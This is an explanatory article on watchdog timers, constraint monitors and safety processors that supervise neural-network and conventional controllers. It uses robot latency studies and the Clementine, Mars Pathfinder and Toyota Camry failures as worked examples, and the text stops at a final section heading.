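# Watchdog timers and dedicated safety processors as independent supervisors of AI control software

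## What an independent supervisor is

An independent supervisor is a set of hardware and software that monitors a machine and its primary controller, and can override the controller. The primary controller is the main software that directs the machine. In newer machines, it is often a neural network, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers fitted supervisors to factory robots, cars, aircraft and spacecraft long before AI ran any of them.

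Most supervisors combine a few standard parts. A watchdog timer is a countdown that the primary controller has to restart at regular intervals; if it runs out, the timer resets the computer or puts the machine into a safe condition. Constraint monitors compare quantities such as speed, force or temperature with fixed limits and intervene when a limit is reached. Both often run on a safety processor, a separate processor used only for this purpose. Engineers keep the supervisor far simpler than the software it monitors so that they can test it thoroughly and sometimes prove it correct.

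### One control cycle, and how it fails

A computer-controlled machine repeatedly senses, computes and acts. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed this cycle on a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. Its primary controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Images from the main camera were about 50 milliseconds (ms) old when they reached the computer, and the joint readings were 26 ms old. The network then took 62 ms on average, and the arms followed a command about 15 ms after the computer issued it. The total delay from light entering the camera to motion was about 127 ms, excluding data transfer and queueing. Each run of the network produces a chunk of 50 future actions, which a separate part of the program sends to the arms 30 to 50 times a second while the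 network works on the next chunk.

Software hangs when it falls into an endless loop or waits for an event that never comes. If the network hung, the arms would not freeze at once. The sending part of the program would still hold up to 50 stored actions, which at 30 a second is more than a second and a half of motion planned from an old picture. A watchdog timer catches a hang as long as the signal that restarts the timer depends on the part that hung, not on the part that is still sending actions.

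The network may instead keep working and answer late. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, tested a small network on a control computer at the DIII-D fusion facility, where it had to answer every millisecond. With four busy programs on the same processor core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, and the median response took 5.3 seconds. Under the same load, it missed none once they gave it real-time priority, which makes the operating system run it ahead of ordinary programs. So a small network can be late because of a scheduling mistake that is known to be fixable. The choice of software also affects response times on robots. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports round trips between 111 and 3,653 ms for one arm on one task, depending on which of four software backends ran the network.

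Much shorter delays than that can make a robot fail at its task. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated objects moving at 0.1 meters per second, so a delay of 100 ms put the target one centimeter from where the network had last located it. Success in one task fell from 71.5% to 40.5%. In another it fell only from 86.5% to 74%, since some tasks tolerate a one-centimeter error. These failures were botched tasks, not injuries, but an arm that acts on an old image of a moving bowl will do the same with a moving hand. A watchdog timer catches late answers as well as hangs if its timeout matches the deadline.

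A watchdog timer won't react to a dangerous command that arrives on time. In the simplest scheme Wu and colleagues tried, the robot replaced each old chunk of actions with the new one without blending them. At one swap, the program commanded a joint to move from -1.0 to -1.8 radians, a jump of 46 degrees, in about a thirtieth of a second. The commanded acceleration peaked at 744 radians per second squared. A constraint monitor on joint speed or acceleration could have blocked the command.

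Controllers that usually complete their tasks can still issue such commands. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) checked simulated robots against limits that included contact force and joint torque. Fifteen controllers that completed over 90% of their tasks still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. These percentages don't estimate injury rates, because one of the limits forbids moving a bystander object more than 5 millimeters. They do show that a high success rate is little evidence that a robot stayed within the limits.

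Some dangerous commands break no limit on force or speed. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle leans on the can. The robot moves the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary test scores the run as a success. Luo and colleagues could score it as unsafe because their simulator gave them the position and contacts of every object, information that a constraint monitor on a real robot does not receive.

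### Why learned controllers need one more

Engineers normally establish trust in control software by testing it and, where the stakes justify the effort, by formal verification, a computer-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Neither method provides much assurance for a large neural network. A single color image of 640 by 480 pixels can take 256^921,600 values, a number about 2.2 million digits long, so tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A proof can cover a whole region of inputs at once, but the regions covered so far are tiny.

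Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem". The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One set of tests covered only vision transformers, an image-processing design, and its two networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The tools had to determine whether the label on a chosen picture stays the same when every pixel value shifts by at most 1/255. Proving this does not show that the label is right, and the two networks mislabel around 40% of ordinary test pictures. Very small controllers can be given broader tests. The contest included one for a simulated quadrotor, with 275 parameters and six inputs, for which the tools had to prove stability over a region of flight states.

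Computing time is the other difficulty. A conventional controller runs much the same short list of instructions in every cycle, so engineers can work out the longest time it could take. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) write that latency can be "measured but not bounded" on hardware such as data-center graphics processors and the Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. They ran one image-recognition network 100,000 times on each of several processors, always with the same input. In the worst run on the Jetson, the slowest answer took 4.4 times as long as the median, and on a data-center graphics processor the ratio reached 23.6. Heat, the operating system and competing work all shift the timing, and the Jetson's worst case kept growing the longer they measured.

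One design pairs a watchdog with a chip that does a fixed amount of work per image. When an obstacle map is late, the watchdog sends the previous map, shifted for the vehicle's movement and marked as stale. In testing, all 300,000 frames produced an output no more than 10.2 ms after the 100 ms deadline. But the old map omits any pedestrian who first came into view during the missed frame. The test also used a lighter stand-in because the full driving network needed about 1.3 seconds per frame on that chip.

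Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that designers should stop treating the model as the trusted component. They propose surrounding it with a monitor and a verified safe controller that can take over, a design known as the Simplex architecture. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea, but standards bodies are moving in the same direction. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The part of its follow-up that gives worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

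### Safe states, isolation, common causes and integrity levels

A safe state is a condition in which the machine can do no harm. For a robot arm on a factory floor, that means standing still with the brakes on. But an airplane cannot stop in flight, and a cooling plant that switches itself off lets the building heat up. For machines like these, the safe state is control by a simple fallback controller backed by a long record or a proof. The machine must also stay in the safe state once it gets there. Kumar, Yang and Schneider note in *Optimizing functional safety for industrial robots* that the robot standard ISO 10218 requires a robot to stay there until someone has corrected the fault.

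Isolation means that a fault in one program or chip cannot change the memory, timing or outputs of another. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) found that an image classifier on a computer's main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 ms when other programs loaded that processor to 75%. The same job on the graphics processor, which those programs did not use, stayed near 10.6 ms. Reserving one core of the main processor for a program gives weaker protection. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that other work on the same computer could still delay that program.

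Separate timing does not protect against the failure of a shared power supply. If one blown fuse disables both the controller and its supervisor, engineers call this a common-cause failure. Chip designers guard against brief shared faults, such as power glitches, by running the same program on two cores and comparing the results. Arteris' *Critical Safety Overview and Definitions* explains that the checking core usually runs one or two clock ticks behind, so that a glitch does not hit both cores at the same step. The delay does not help against a design error, because two copies of a wrong program give the same wrong answer. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes this point about redundancy in general. This is a good reason to build the supervisor differently from the primary controller instead of adding a second copy.

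An integrity level specifies how reliable a safety function must be. The general standard, IEC 61508, defines safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Machinery designers also use performance levels (PL) a to e, from ISO 13849, and carmakers use ASIL A to D, from ISO 26262. In the older editions that Kumar and colleagues cite, an industrial robot needs SIL 2 or PL d, and no single fault may disable the safety function. Pilz's *IEC 62061* puts SIL 2 at less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation, and each higher level divides that limit by ten.

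Those rates cover only random hardware failures. As itemis points out, faults in a specification or in software have no meaningful probability, so IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at each higher level. A neural network's mistakes count as software faults, and nobody can write a full specification of a well-folded shirt to develop the network against. An integrity level is much easier to achieve for the supervisor.

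### The time budget

Detecting a fault helps only if enough time remains to act on it. Start a clock when the fault occurs. The supervisor takes some time to detect the fault, the brakes or switches take some time to react, and the machine takes some time to come to a stop or otherwise reach its safe state. All of that has to fit into the time in which the fault, left alone, would do harm:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{react}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

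Carmakers call the right-hand side the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the ISO 26262 definition, which is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. In a safety manual for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments tells designers to check often enough that the chip reaches a safe state within that interval, and likens the interval to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508.

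Suppose an arm is moving at 1 meter per second toward a hand 40 centimeters away, so it would hit the hand in 400 ms. The supervisor needs 100 ms to detect the fault, and the brakes need 50 ms to engage. They then slow the arm at 5 meters per second squared, stopping it in another 200 ms. The total is 350 ms, within the 400 ms available. The arm travels 10 centimeters before detection, 5 more before the brakes engage and 10 while braking, so it stops 15 centimeters short of the hand. If detection takes 300 ms instead, the arm has traveled 35 centimeters by the time the brakes engage, and it hits the hand at about 0.7 meters per second.

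Assuming a steady speed is optimistic, though. If the faulty command also accelerates the arm at 5 meters per second squared, harm is only about 250 ms away. When the quick supervisor engages the brakes after 100 ms, the arm is already moving at 1.75 meters per second, so it takes longer to stop and hits the hand at a little over 1 meter per second. Because a supervisor that is fast enough for one fault can be too slow for a worse one, designers have to set the time budget by the worst fault they can credibly expect.

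Detection speed also has limits. On the T-shirt robot, a supervisor that relied on the main camera would spend half of its 100 ms waiting for the picture. A watchdog timer's timeout must also be at least as long as the slowest healthy answer, or it will cause false trips, which are interventions when nothing dangerous is happening. If that robot's network had the same spread of response times as the one Que and colleagues timed on the Jetson, its slowest healthy answer would take about 270 ms. With a timeout that long, most of the 400 ms would pass before braking began.

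The time to harm is probably the least certain of these numbers. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* observes that carmakers can definitively record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazard begins.

### Two questions to ask of any supervisor

A supervisor can detect only faults that affect the quantities it measures. A watchdog timer registers only whether a signal arrived on time. A force monitor registers a hard push but not a bottle leaning on a can. In the time budget, a fault that affects none of the measured quantities has an infinite detection time.

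A supervisor may share a power supply, a clock, a sensor or a design team's mistaken assumption with the system it supervises. Even a small overlap can have a measurable effect. The watchdog that Que and colleagues built overran its deadline by up to 10.2 ms because it ran as a program on the board's main processor and had to wait for that processor to wake it. They write that a timer in separate circuitry would remove the delay, but they had not built one.

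## How a watchdog timer detects a hang, shown on two spacecraft

A watchdog timer is usually the cheapest part of a supervisor. Two spacecraft from the 1990s show what such a timer can do and where it falls short. Neither carried AI, but each one's computer hung where no engineer could physically reach it.

### Clementine

The U.S. Defense Department launched Clementine, a small probe, in January 1994 to test new sensors. It mapped the Moon for two months and then left lunar orbit for the asteroid Geographos. Its Honeywell 1750 computer handled telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft radios to Earth. The computer could also fire the thrusters in emergencies, but ground controllers commanded all routine firings.

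*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, by the embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle (2011), gives the fullest account of what followed. On May 7 the computer raised a floating-point exception, which reports an error in a calculation with fractional numbers, such as division by zero. The software had properly handled about 3,000 of these before, but this time the telemetry began to vary wildly and then froze. For 20 minutes controllers sent software resets, which the running program has to carry out itself, and nothing happened. A hardware reset, which acts directly on the processor's circuits, brought the spacecraft back. By then the thrusters had burned nearly all the fuel and set Clementine spinning at 80 revolutions per minute, and the team had to give up the asteroid.

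The designers had written a software timeout to shut off a thruster that stayed on too long. But the timeout was part of the software that hung, so it stopped too. The 1750 also had a hardware watchdog timer, which the project left unused over the lead software designer's objections. The thruster valves closed when the computer was reset, and the watchdog, with a timeout of one second, could have reset it 20 minutes earlier.

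The software team wished they had used it, but noted that a simple watchdog might have missed the fault. That depends on what the computer was doing, and the accounts differ. A 2007 article from the Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures on US national security space missions, describes a computer that froze just after commanding a thruster to fire. A frozen computer sends no signals, so even the simplest watchdog would have triggered. In Ganssle's reading, the code ran out of control and opened valves it should not have, and such code may keep restarting the timer by accident. When Ganssle first wrote about the failure, in *Crash and Burn* (2000), he knew of a memo called "How Clementine Really Failed and What NEAR can Learn" but could not obtain it.

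Sources agree more that the project ran short of time. The Space Studies Board's *Mission Implementation*, a chapter from a review of the mission, puts the development schedule at 22 months and reports that Clementine launched before the team had written and tested all its software. The computer crashed often, and before May 7 controllers on the ground had revived it about 16 times by commanding a hardware reset, which a watchdog triggers automatically. The Aerospace Corporation adds that engineers had prepared software patches but not uploaded them. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) describes a case whose details fit Clementine, in which an upload of new flight software left out a patch for a defective countdown timer.

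According to the Aerospace Corporation, the engineers of NEAR, the next American asteroid probe, concluded that the thruster cutoff should be hard-wired so that it works without the computer. In December 1998 NEAR's thrusters fired thousands of times after what the article calls a similar computer crash, and the hard-wired timer cut each firing short. The official investigation gives less support for this account of the timer's success. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports that more than 128 simulations could not fully explain the firings. NEAR survived but lost 29 kilograms of fuel.

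### Mars Pathfinder

After Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, its computer reset itself during a day's work on the surface. Popular accounts, including Ganssle's, credit a watchdog timer with saving the mission. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, describes a different mechanism.

A single processor ran the whole spacecraft. Its operating system switched between separate programs, called tasks, and a higher-priority task could interrupt a lower-priority one. The processor exchanged data with the instruments over a shared cable, the bus, in cycles of 0.125 seconds. At the start of each cycle, the bus carried out the exchanges planned for that cycle. A distribution task then passed the new data to the tasks that needed them. Toward the end of the cycle, a scheduling task set up the exchanges for the next one. The scheduling task had almost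 the highest priority, the distribution task ranked slightly below it, and the task for the weather instrument ranked near the bottom. In every cycle, the scheduling and distribution tasks each checked that the other had finished.

The distribution task sent weather data through a message channel. A lock on a list used by this channel let only one task change the list at a time. The fault occurred only when medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock, and the distribution task then tried to send new data. The distribution task had to wait for the lock, but the medium-priority tasks kept the processor busy, so the weather task could not run to release it. When the scheduling task next ran, the distribution task had still not finished, so the scheduling task declared an error and the computer reset.

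Engineers call this priority inversion, in which an urgent task waits for less urgent ones that have nothing to do with its work. None of the tasks involved was faulty, and the processor kept executing instructions throughout.

So the reset came from one task checking in software whether another had met its deadline, not from a watchdog timer. If the processor itself had frozen, the scheduling task would not have run and the check would never have happened, which is how Clementine's thruster timeout failed. A hardware timer that the scheduling task restarted in every cycle would have caught such a freeze, but it would have missed Pathfinder's fault, because the scheduling task was still running on time.

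The reset restarted all the hardware and software. Data already in memory survived, but the reset canceled the rest of that day's commands, and the team had to repeat them the next day. To find the cause, the team ran the same activities repeatedly in the lab. The flight software could record task and lock activity, but they used this recorder only on the ground because it produced more data than the spacecraft could send home. The fault appeared in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the cause obvious.

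The team fixed the problem by switching on priority inheritance, an option that gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. The weather task would then outrank the medium-priority tasks until it released the lock. Wind River, which made the operating system, had left the option off by default to save processor time. One global setting controlled the option for all locks of this type, so the team tested the change extensively for side effects before sending it to Mars.

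### From a simple timeout to a supervisor task

Watchdog designs differ in what the software must do to prevent a reset. The simplest accepts any signal at any time before the timeout. It detects a halted processor or a program stuck in a loop that sends no signal, but it misses a program stuck in a loop that sends one. It also fails if the signal comes from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals regardless of what the main program is doing. The interrupt can keep sending the signal after the main program hangs, so Ganssle wants the signal in the main loop.

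A watchdog that requires two different values is less likely to be reset by accident. On Motorola's 68332 processor, the program has to write 55 and AA in hexadecimal. But memory tests often write the same two numbers, so a runaway memory test could keep resetting the timer.

Ganssle adds a running total that shows whether the program has passed through its whole loop. The program sets a variable to 5555 at the top of the loop, adds 1111 partway through and 2222 at the end, and sends the signal only if the total is 8888. If the program skips the middle step, the total is 7777, so the program halts and the timer runs out. If crashed code jumps directly to the signal instruction, it sends one false signal. A second check immediately afterward then halts the program, so the reset comes one timeout late.

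Unlike these two methods, a windowed watchdog sets a minimum time between signals, so it resets the computer if a signal comes too early as well as too late. Some of Freescale's ColdFire+ chips accept the signal only in the last quarter of the timeout period. Ganssle argues for this design on the grounds that a crashed program that still does anything will probably run much faster or slower than normal. A windowed watchdog won't detect a program that runs at its normal speed on corrupted data.

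A question-and-answer watchdog also tests some of the program's calculations. It sends the program a number, and the program must return the correct answer within the window. With a one-byte answer, a random reply is right once in 256 tries, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is about one in 10^24. Correct answers copied from a table show little more than that the reply routine is running, but if each stage of the loop contributes part of the calculation, a skipped stage or a faulty arithmetic circuit leads to a wrong answer. A healthy processor can still answer every question correctly while sending a dangerous command to a motor.

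In a program with many tasks, one task can die while another keeps sending correct signals. This gap matters in the case of Toyota's throttle controller. Ganssle's remedy is a supervisor task, the only task allowed to signal the hardware timer. Every other task adds one to its own counter each time it runs, and the supervisor checks at regular intervals that each count is between a minimum and a maximum. For example, a task that should run every 50 ms should have a count of about 20 after one second. If all the counts are in range, the supervisor resets them to zero and signals the timer; otherwise, it halts and lets the timer run out.

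Ganssle finds the limits for less regular tasks by running the product's full set of tests for a day or a week and recording the highest and lowest counts. Tasks that run only once an hour need a separate, much longer limit. On the T-shirt-folding robot, the neural network would need its own counter besides the one for the part that sends actions to the arms. A minimum count would then also catch a network whose outputs come too late.

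Detecting a hang by checking every task takes time. Suppose the supervisor task checks once a second, requires at least 15 runs of the 50 ms task, and signals a hardware timer with a timeout of 1.2 seconds. If the 50 ms task stops just after its fifteenth run, 0.75 seconds into the interval, its count is high enough to pass, and the supervisor still signals the timer at the end of that second. The next check fails, so the supervisor sends no signal, and the timer runs out 1.2 seconds after the last one, or 1.45 seconds after the task stopped. The arm in the earlier time-budget example would have hit the hand after 0.4 seconds. A supervisor task on a machine like that has to check far more often than once a second.

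### Keeping the timer out of the software's reach

Many processors include a watchdog timer on the chip, and most of these timers share the processor's clock. If a bad solder joint stops that clock, the timer stops along with the program and cannot trigger a reset. If the clock slows down, the timer does not detect it, because the timeout lengthens by the same factor as the program's running time. Ganssle therefore prefers a separate chip with its own clock and, if the budget allows, suggests a second small processor, which cost about fifty cents at the time.

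The software must also be unable to change the timer's settings. Some Texas Instruments chips lock the watchdog's settings behind a code, but a runaway program could unlock them. Motorola's MCF5204 offers stronger protection because it accepts settings only once after each start. However, it also lets software change the address where the processor begins after a reset, so a crashed program could still prevent the processor from recovering.

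The reset should also cover the peripherals, the chips that drive motors, valves and communications. Runaway code may have put any of them into an abnormal mode, and restarting only the processor can leave them there. On Clementine, resetting the peripherals mattered most because the thrusters kept firing until the hardware reset closed their valves. Ganssle wants a reset wire to every peripheral because a command sent by software may get lost in other traffic.

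Two processors can also watch each other by exchanging regular messages, with each resetting the other if the messages stop. This needs very little extra circuitry, but it allows a faulty processor to reset a healthy one.

### Choosing a window for a 10 ms loop

Suppose a control program starts its loop exactly every 10 ms and sends its signal when the work is finished, 4 to 6 ms later. This variation in timing is called jitter. The gap between two signals varies by twice as much as the signal itself: a late signal followed by an early one leaves a gap of 8 ms, and an early one followed by a late one leaves 12 ms. The watchdog's own clock may also be off, say by 10% in either direction. If the window opens at $W_{\text{open}}$ and closes at $W_{\text{close}}$ after the previous signal, a healthy program stays inside it when

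$$1.1\,W_{\text{open}} \le 8\ \text{ms} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\,W_{\text{close}} \ge 12\ \text{ms}$$

The window must therefore open by 7.2 ms and close no earlier than 13.4 ms. Rounding outward gives 7 and 14 ms. Because of the clock error, the real window opens between 6.3 and 7.7 ms and closes between 12.6 and 15.4 ms.

Detection takes longest when the program hangs just after sending a signal. The watchdog then fires up to 15.4 ms later, by which time an arm moving at 1 meter per second has traveled about 1.5 centimeters. A runaway loop that signals every 5 ms triggers a reset with its first early signal, but the watchdog does not detect one that signals every 9 ms.

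The range of 8 to 12 ms came from an assumption about the program, and a rare longer delay would cause a false trip. At 100 signals a second, there are 8.64 million gaps in a day. If one in a million is too long, there are about nine false trips a day. To keep false trips to no more than one a year, fewer than one gap in three billion can be too long.

Testing alone can hardly establish a rate that low. An hour without a false trip covers 360,000 gaps. If long gaps occur independently, this result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than one gap in 120,000 is too long, which would still allow 72 false trips a day. By the same calculation, it would take about three years of testing without a false trip to support a rate of one a year. In practice, long delays tend to come in bursts when the processor is busy, so an hour without a false trip in the lab is even weaker evidence. Designers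 need either an analysis of the longest time the loop can take or a wider window.

Closing the window at 25 ms would let the program miss one signal without a reset, because the gap between signals would then be at most 22 ms and the window never closes before 22.5 ms. The worst detection delay would rise to 27.5 ms, still well within the 100 ms that the arm in the earlier example had for detection. This setting is probably better for a machine that can safely miss one cycle, but the watchdog would also accept a program running permanently at half speed.

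### Reset or safe state

Resetting the computer does not by itself make the machine safe. While the software loads, something else has to hold the brakes on or the valves closed. The machine must also remain safe if the software never starts again. Ganssle mentions a digital camera that wrote faulty data to its permanent memory and could never be turned on again.

He also saw a safe state fail because software could cancel it. A gauge used a strong radioactive source to measure the thickness of hot steel. When a hardware fault crashed its program, the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter. An engineering vice president put his head in the path of the beam, and the crashed code, still executing something, made the watchdog circuit reopen the shutter. A latch that only a person could release would have kept it closed. The rule for industrial robots likewise requires a machine to stay in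 its safe state until someone has corrected the fault.

Some designers object that a full reset is too drastic when a single task has failed. QNX's *Software watchdog* proposes that the operating system catch the error and hand control to a program that chooses a suitable recovery, with the hardware timer kept for cases where the chip itself is stuck. Ganssle argues that only an immediate reset of the processor and its peripherals is effective, because nobody can be sure of the processor's state after a timeout. He once traced a fault to interference from a motor in another room, which had put a processor into an undocumented mode that only a reset could end.

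The two positions differ mainly in how much they rely on the operating system after a fault. QNX's proposal is for systems with memory protection, which stops a failing program from overwriting other programs' memory. It works only if the operating system can still respond. A hardware timer behind the software watchdog covers the remaining cases. Memfault's *A Guide to Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* shows how to combine the two.

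A more serious objection is that resets hide bugs. One company with several thousand units in the field found that its product had become slow to respond. An unconnected input was crashing the processor up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog restarted it so smoothly that users noticed only the delay. Even a team that knows about a fault may put off fixing it. Pathfinder's engineers had seen their problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave it a low priority partly because they knew the spacecraft would reset and recover. Reeves defends that decision, arguing that the entry and landing software needed the team's attention more.

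Recording every reset and its cause answers this objection. Some circuits interrupt the program so that it can save a record of its state, then force the reset a moment later. Dallas Semiconductor's DS80C320 leaves 128 processor cycles between the interrupt and the reset. Ganssle (2004), in *Great Watchdogs*, approves of using the interrupt for record-keeping but warns against using it to make dangerous hardware safe, because the processor may no longer work. He assigns that job to an external circuit.

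Resets can also repeat endlessly, because each one restarts the same software with the same bug, and the computer hangs again if the conditions that caused the hang are still there. Pathfinder probably avoided this because each reset canceled the day's remaining commands, and with them the heavy workload that had set off the fault. Switching to a backup computer does not help if it runs the same program. The Aerospace Corporation cites the Ariane 501 rocket, whose backup unit took over from the first, met the same error and shut down too.

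The usual protection is to keep a reset count in memory that survives a restart. After, say, three resets in ten minutes, the supervisor stops restarting the primary controller and puts the machine into its safe state.

Designers have to test the switch to the safe state as carefully as the watchdog itself. NEAR's trouble in 1998 began when the main engine's normal jolt at ignition exceeded an acceleration limit that engineers had set too low, and the software shut the engine down. Hoffman and colleagues found that the command script for an aborted burn was missing a command. This omission made the spacecraft tumble and waste fuel, and NEAR reached its asteroid 13 months late. Ganssle reports that two different versions of the flight software were both numbered 1.11, and that the one with the correct script had stayed on the ground.

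## Toyota's throttle controller and the faults its watchdog could not see

A watchdog timer can easily miss a partial hang, in which one task stops while the rest of the program keeps running. The best-documented example is probably the engine computer of the 2005 Toyota Camry. Its software was hand-written and contained no AI, but few supervisors have received so much outside scrutiny. NASA engineers studied the design in 2010 for the US road-safety regulator, and experts for both sides argued over it in court in 2013.

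The lawsuit, Bookout v. Toyota, followed a crash in Oklahoma in September 2007. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a research firm critical of Toyota, gives the plaintiffs' account. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway when she lost control of the throttle, and the brakes did not stop the car. She pulled the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark from the right rear tire, but the car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle software, and Toyota blamed driver error.

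### Two processors and 24 tasks

The throttle is a valve that controls how much air reaches the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. In older cars, a cable connects it to the accelerator pedal. In the Camry, sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer calculated how far an electric motor should open the valve.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, led a team that spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, lists 24 tasks on the computer's main processor, all of which should run all the time. The most important was known at the trial as Task X because the court kept its real name secret. It read the accelerator pedal and calculated the throttle command, the angle to which the throttle valve should open. A separate motor control task read this command from memory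 and moved the valve. Normally, the software recalculated the command every 8 ms.

The computer had several safe states. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists modes that limited the throttle, held the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute by cutting fuel, or shut the engine off. In another mode, the computer switched off the throttle motor, and a spring held the valve 6.5 degrees open. Any of these would have kept the engine's power low if something had detected the fault and triggered it.

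### How one bit could stop a task

The operating system kept a table in memory with one bit for each task, and it ran a task only while that task's bit was set. If the bit changed to zero, the task did not run again until the computer restarted. Radiation can flip a bit like this, and so can a bug that writes data to the wrong address.

Toyota protected many important variables by storing a second copy so that the software could detect a mismatch, but Barr found no second copy of the task table or the throttle command. The 2005 Camry's memory also lacked the circuitry that detects and corrects flipped bits, although Barr said Toyota had told NASA it was there.

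Barr also described a way for software to damage the table. Programs keep the data of unfinished functions in an area of memory called the stack. He calculated that the Camry's stack could fill to 94% of its 4,096 bytes, whereas Toyota had told NASA 41%. His figure left out functions that call themselves, which can use an unpredictable amount of additional memory. The operating system's data lay just past the end of the stack, so an overflow could overwrite it. An overflow could therefore plausibly kill a task, but Barr could not identify with certainty a specific defect that had done so on the road.

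Suppose Task X stops running while the throttle command is 50%. The motor control task keeps reading 50% from memory and holding the valve half open, even after the driver lifts off the pedal. The T-shirt-folding robot's stored actions would run out less than two seconds after a hang, but the Camry's old command had no time limit. If Task X had attached a count to every new command, the motor control task could have detected within a few cycles that the count had stopped rising.

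### Why the watchdog did not react

The main processor had a hardware watchdog timer, but a timer interrupt sent the signals that kept it from resetting the processor, an arrangement that Ganssle warns against. The signals continued even when most of the tasks had stopped running. The only task that caused a reset when it stopped was one that ran every millisecond.

Toyota had designed the watchdog's software to detect overload, when the processor has more work than it can finish in time. Barr testified that it did this poorly too, and could let an overload last up to 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 miles per hour travels 30 meters. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor, was the plaintiffs' other software expert and did not see the source code himself. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014), he adds that a dead task reduces the processor's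 load, so losing Task X moved the processor further from the overload this watchdog was designed to detect.

The operating system returned error codes when it had a problem with a task, which gave the information the watchdog needed, but Toyota's software discarded most of them. A supervisor task with a counter for each of the other tasks, as in Ganssle's design, would also have detected that Task X had stopped running. Barr says that another Toyota of the same year, the 2005 Prius, had a better watchdog.

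### Fail-safes in the wrong place

Toyota's software had fail-safe modes for a misbehaving throttle, but according to Barr, all five that NASA described ran inside Task X, as did most of the code that records faults for a mechanic. When Task X died, throttle control and the protection against its faults stopped together. The two were not in separate fault containment regions, Koopman's term for parts of a system whose faults cannot spread beyond them. He argues that no such region can reliably check itself, because a fault may corrupt the check as well.

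A second processor, the monitor chip, sat outside that region and ran its own software, written by the supplier Denso. Three of its checks, the "system guards", covered the path from the throttle command to the valve. They had no independent information about what the driver wanted. If a stale command called for 50% and the valve stood at 50%, these checks detected no fault, even if the driver's foot was off the pedal.

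The monitor chip's remaining defense was the brake echo check, in which the main processor reported the state of the brake pedal back to the chip. When Task X died, that report stopped changing. If the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip detected the mismatch and forced the throttle to idle about 200 ms later. About three seconds after that, it stalled the engine.

This check was a safeguard, but it could not detect that the task had died until the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task died had to lift their foot off the pedal completely, which few people would do in a car that is speeding up. Barr argued that a deliberate defense against runaway acceleration would never require that.

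Koopman found another weakness on the monitor chip. The Camry had two accelerator sensors so that the computer could compare their readings, but both signals reached the main processor through the same input circuits on that chip. A fault in those circuits could corrupt both readings and still leave them in agreement. The second sensor could not prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

No one outside the supplier had checked the chip's software before the lawsuit. A Toyota engineer testified that the company did not receive the source code or hold a design review of it. NASA did not analyze it either.

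### Killing the tasks one at a time

Barr's slides list, for each of the 24 tasks, what happened when that task alone stopped running. The results come from the source code and from vehicle tests by an expert on each side.

| Result of the task's death | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| No detection in at least one vehicle test | 15 |
| Reset by the watchdog | 1 |
| Throttle cut or engine stall, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |
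| Engine stall triggered by another electronic check | 2 |
| Engine stall for mechanical reasons | 2 |

The computer detected the death of four tasks, including Task X, only after a pedal moved. The two mechanical stalls happened because the engine could not run without the tasks involved, not because a supervisor intervened.

Eight of the 15 undetected deaths were of tasks that turn the spark on or off in one cylinder, and losing one of those would more likely make the engine run roughly than make the car accelerate out of control. A death listed as undetected in the table may have been detected in other tests. The count is therefore better evidence about the watchdog, which detected one death in 24, than about the danger to drivers.

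Two further tests show what could happen when Task X died. In the first, the task died while cruise control was bringing the car back up to 68 miles per hour. Task X was also supposed to detect when the car reached that speed, so the car kept accelerating past 90. This lasted about 30 seconds, until the driver pressed the brake. In the second, the driver was holding down both pedals at about 45 miles per hour. No fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, long enough for a car at that speed to travel some 600 meters. The throttle closed only after the driver's foot came fully off the brake.

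Testing cannot cover every way for tasks to fail together. With 24 tasks, there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, combinations of live and dead tasks. At one test a minute, testing them all would take about 32 years, even without varying the speed or pedal positions. A supervisor that checks every task does not have to account for each combination, because any one missing count is enough to stop its signal.

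### What NASA and the regulator concluded

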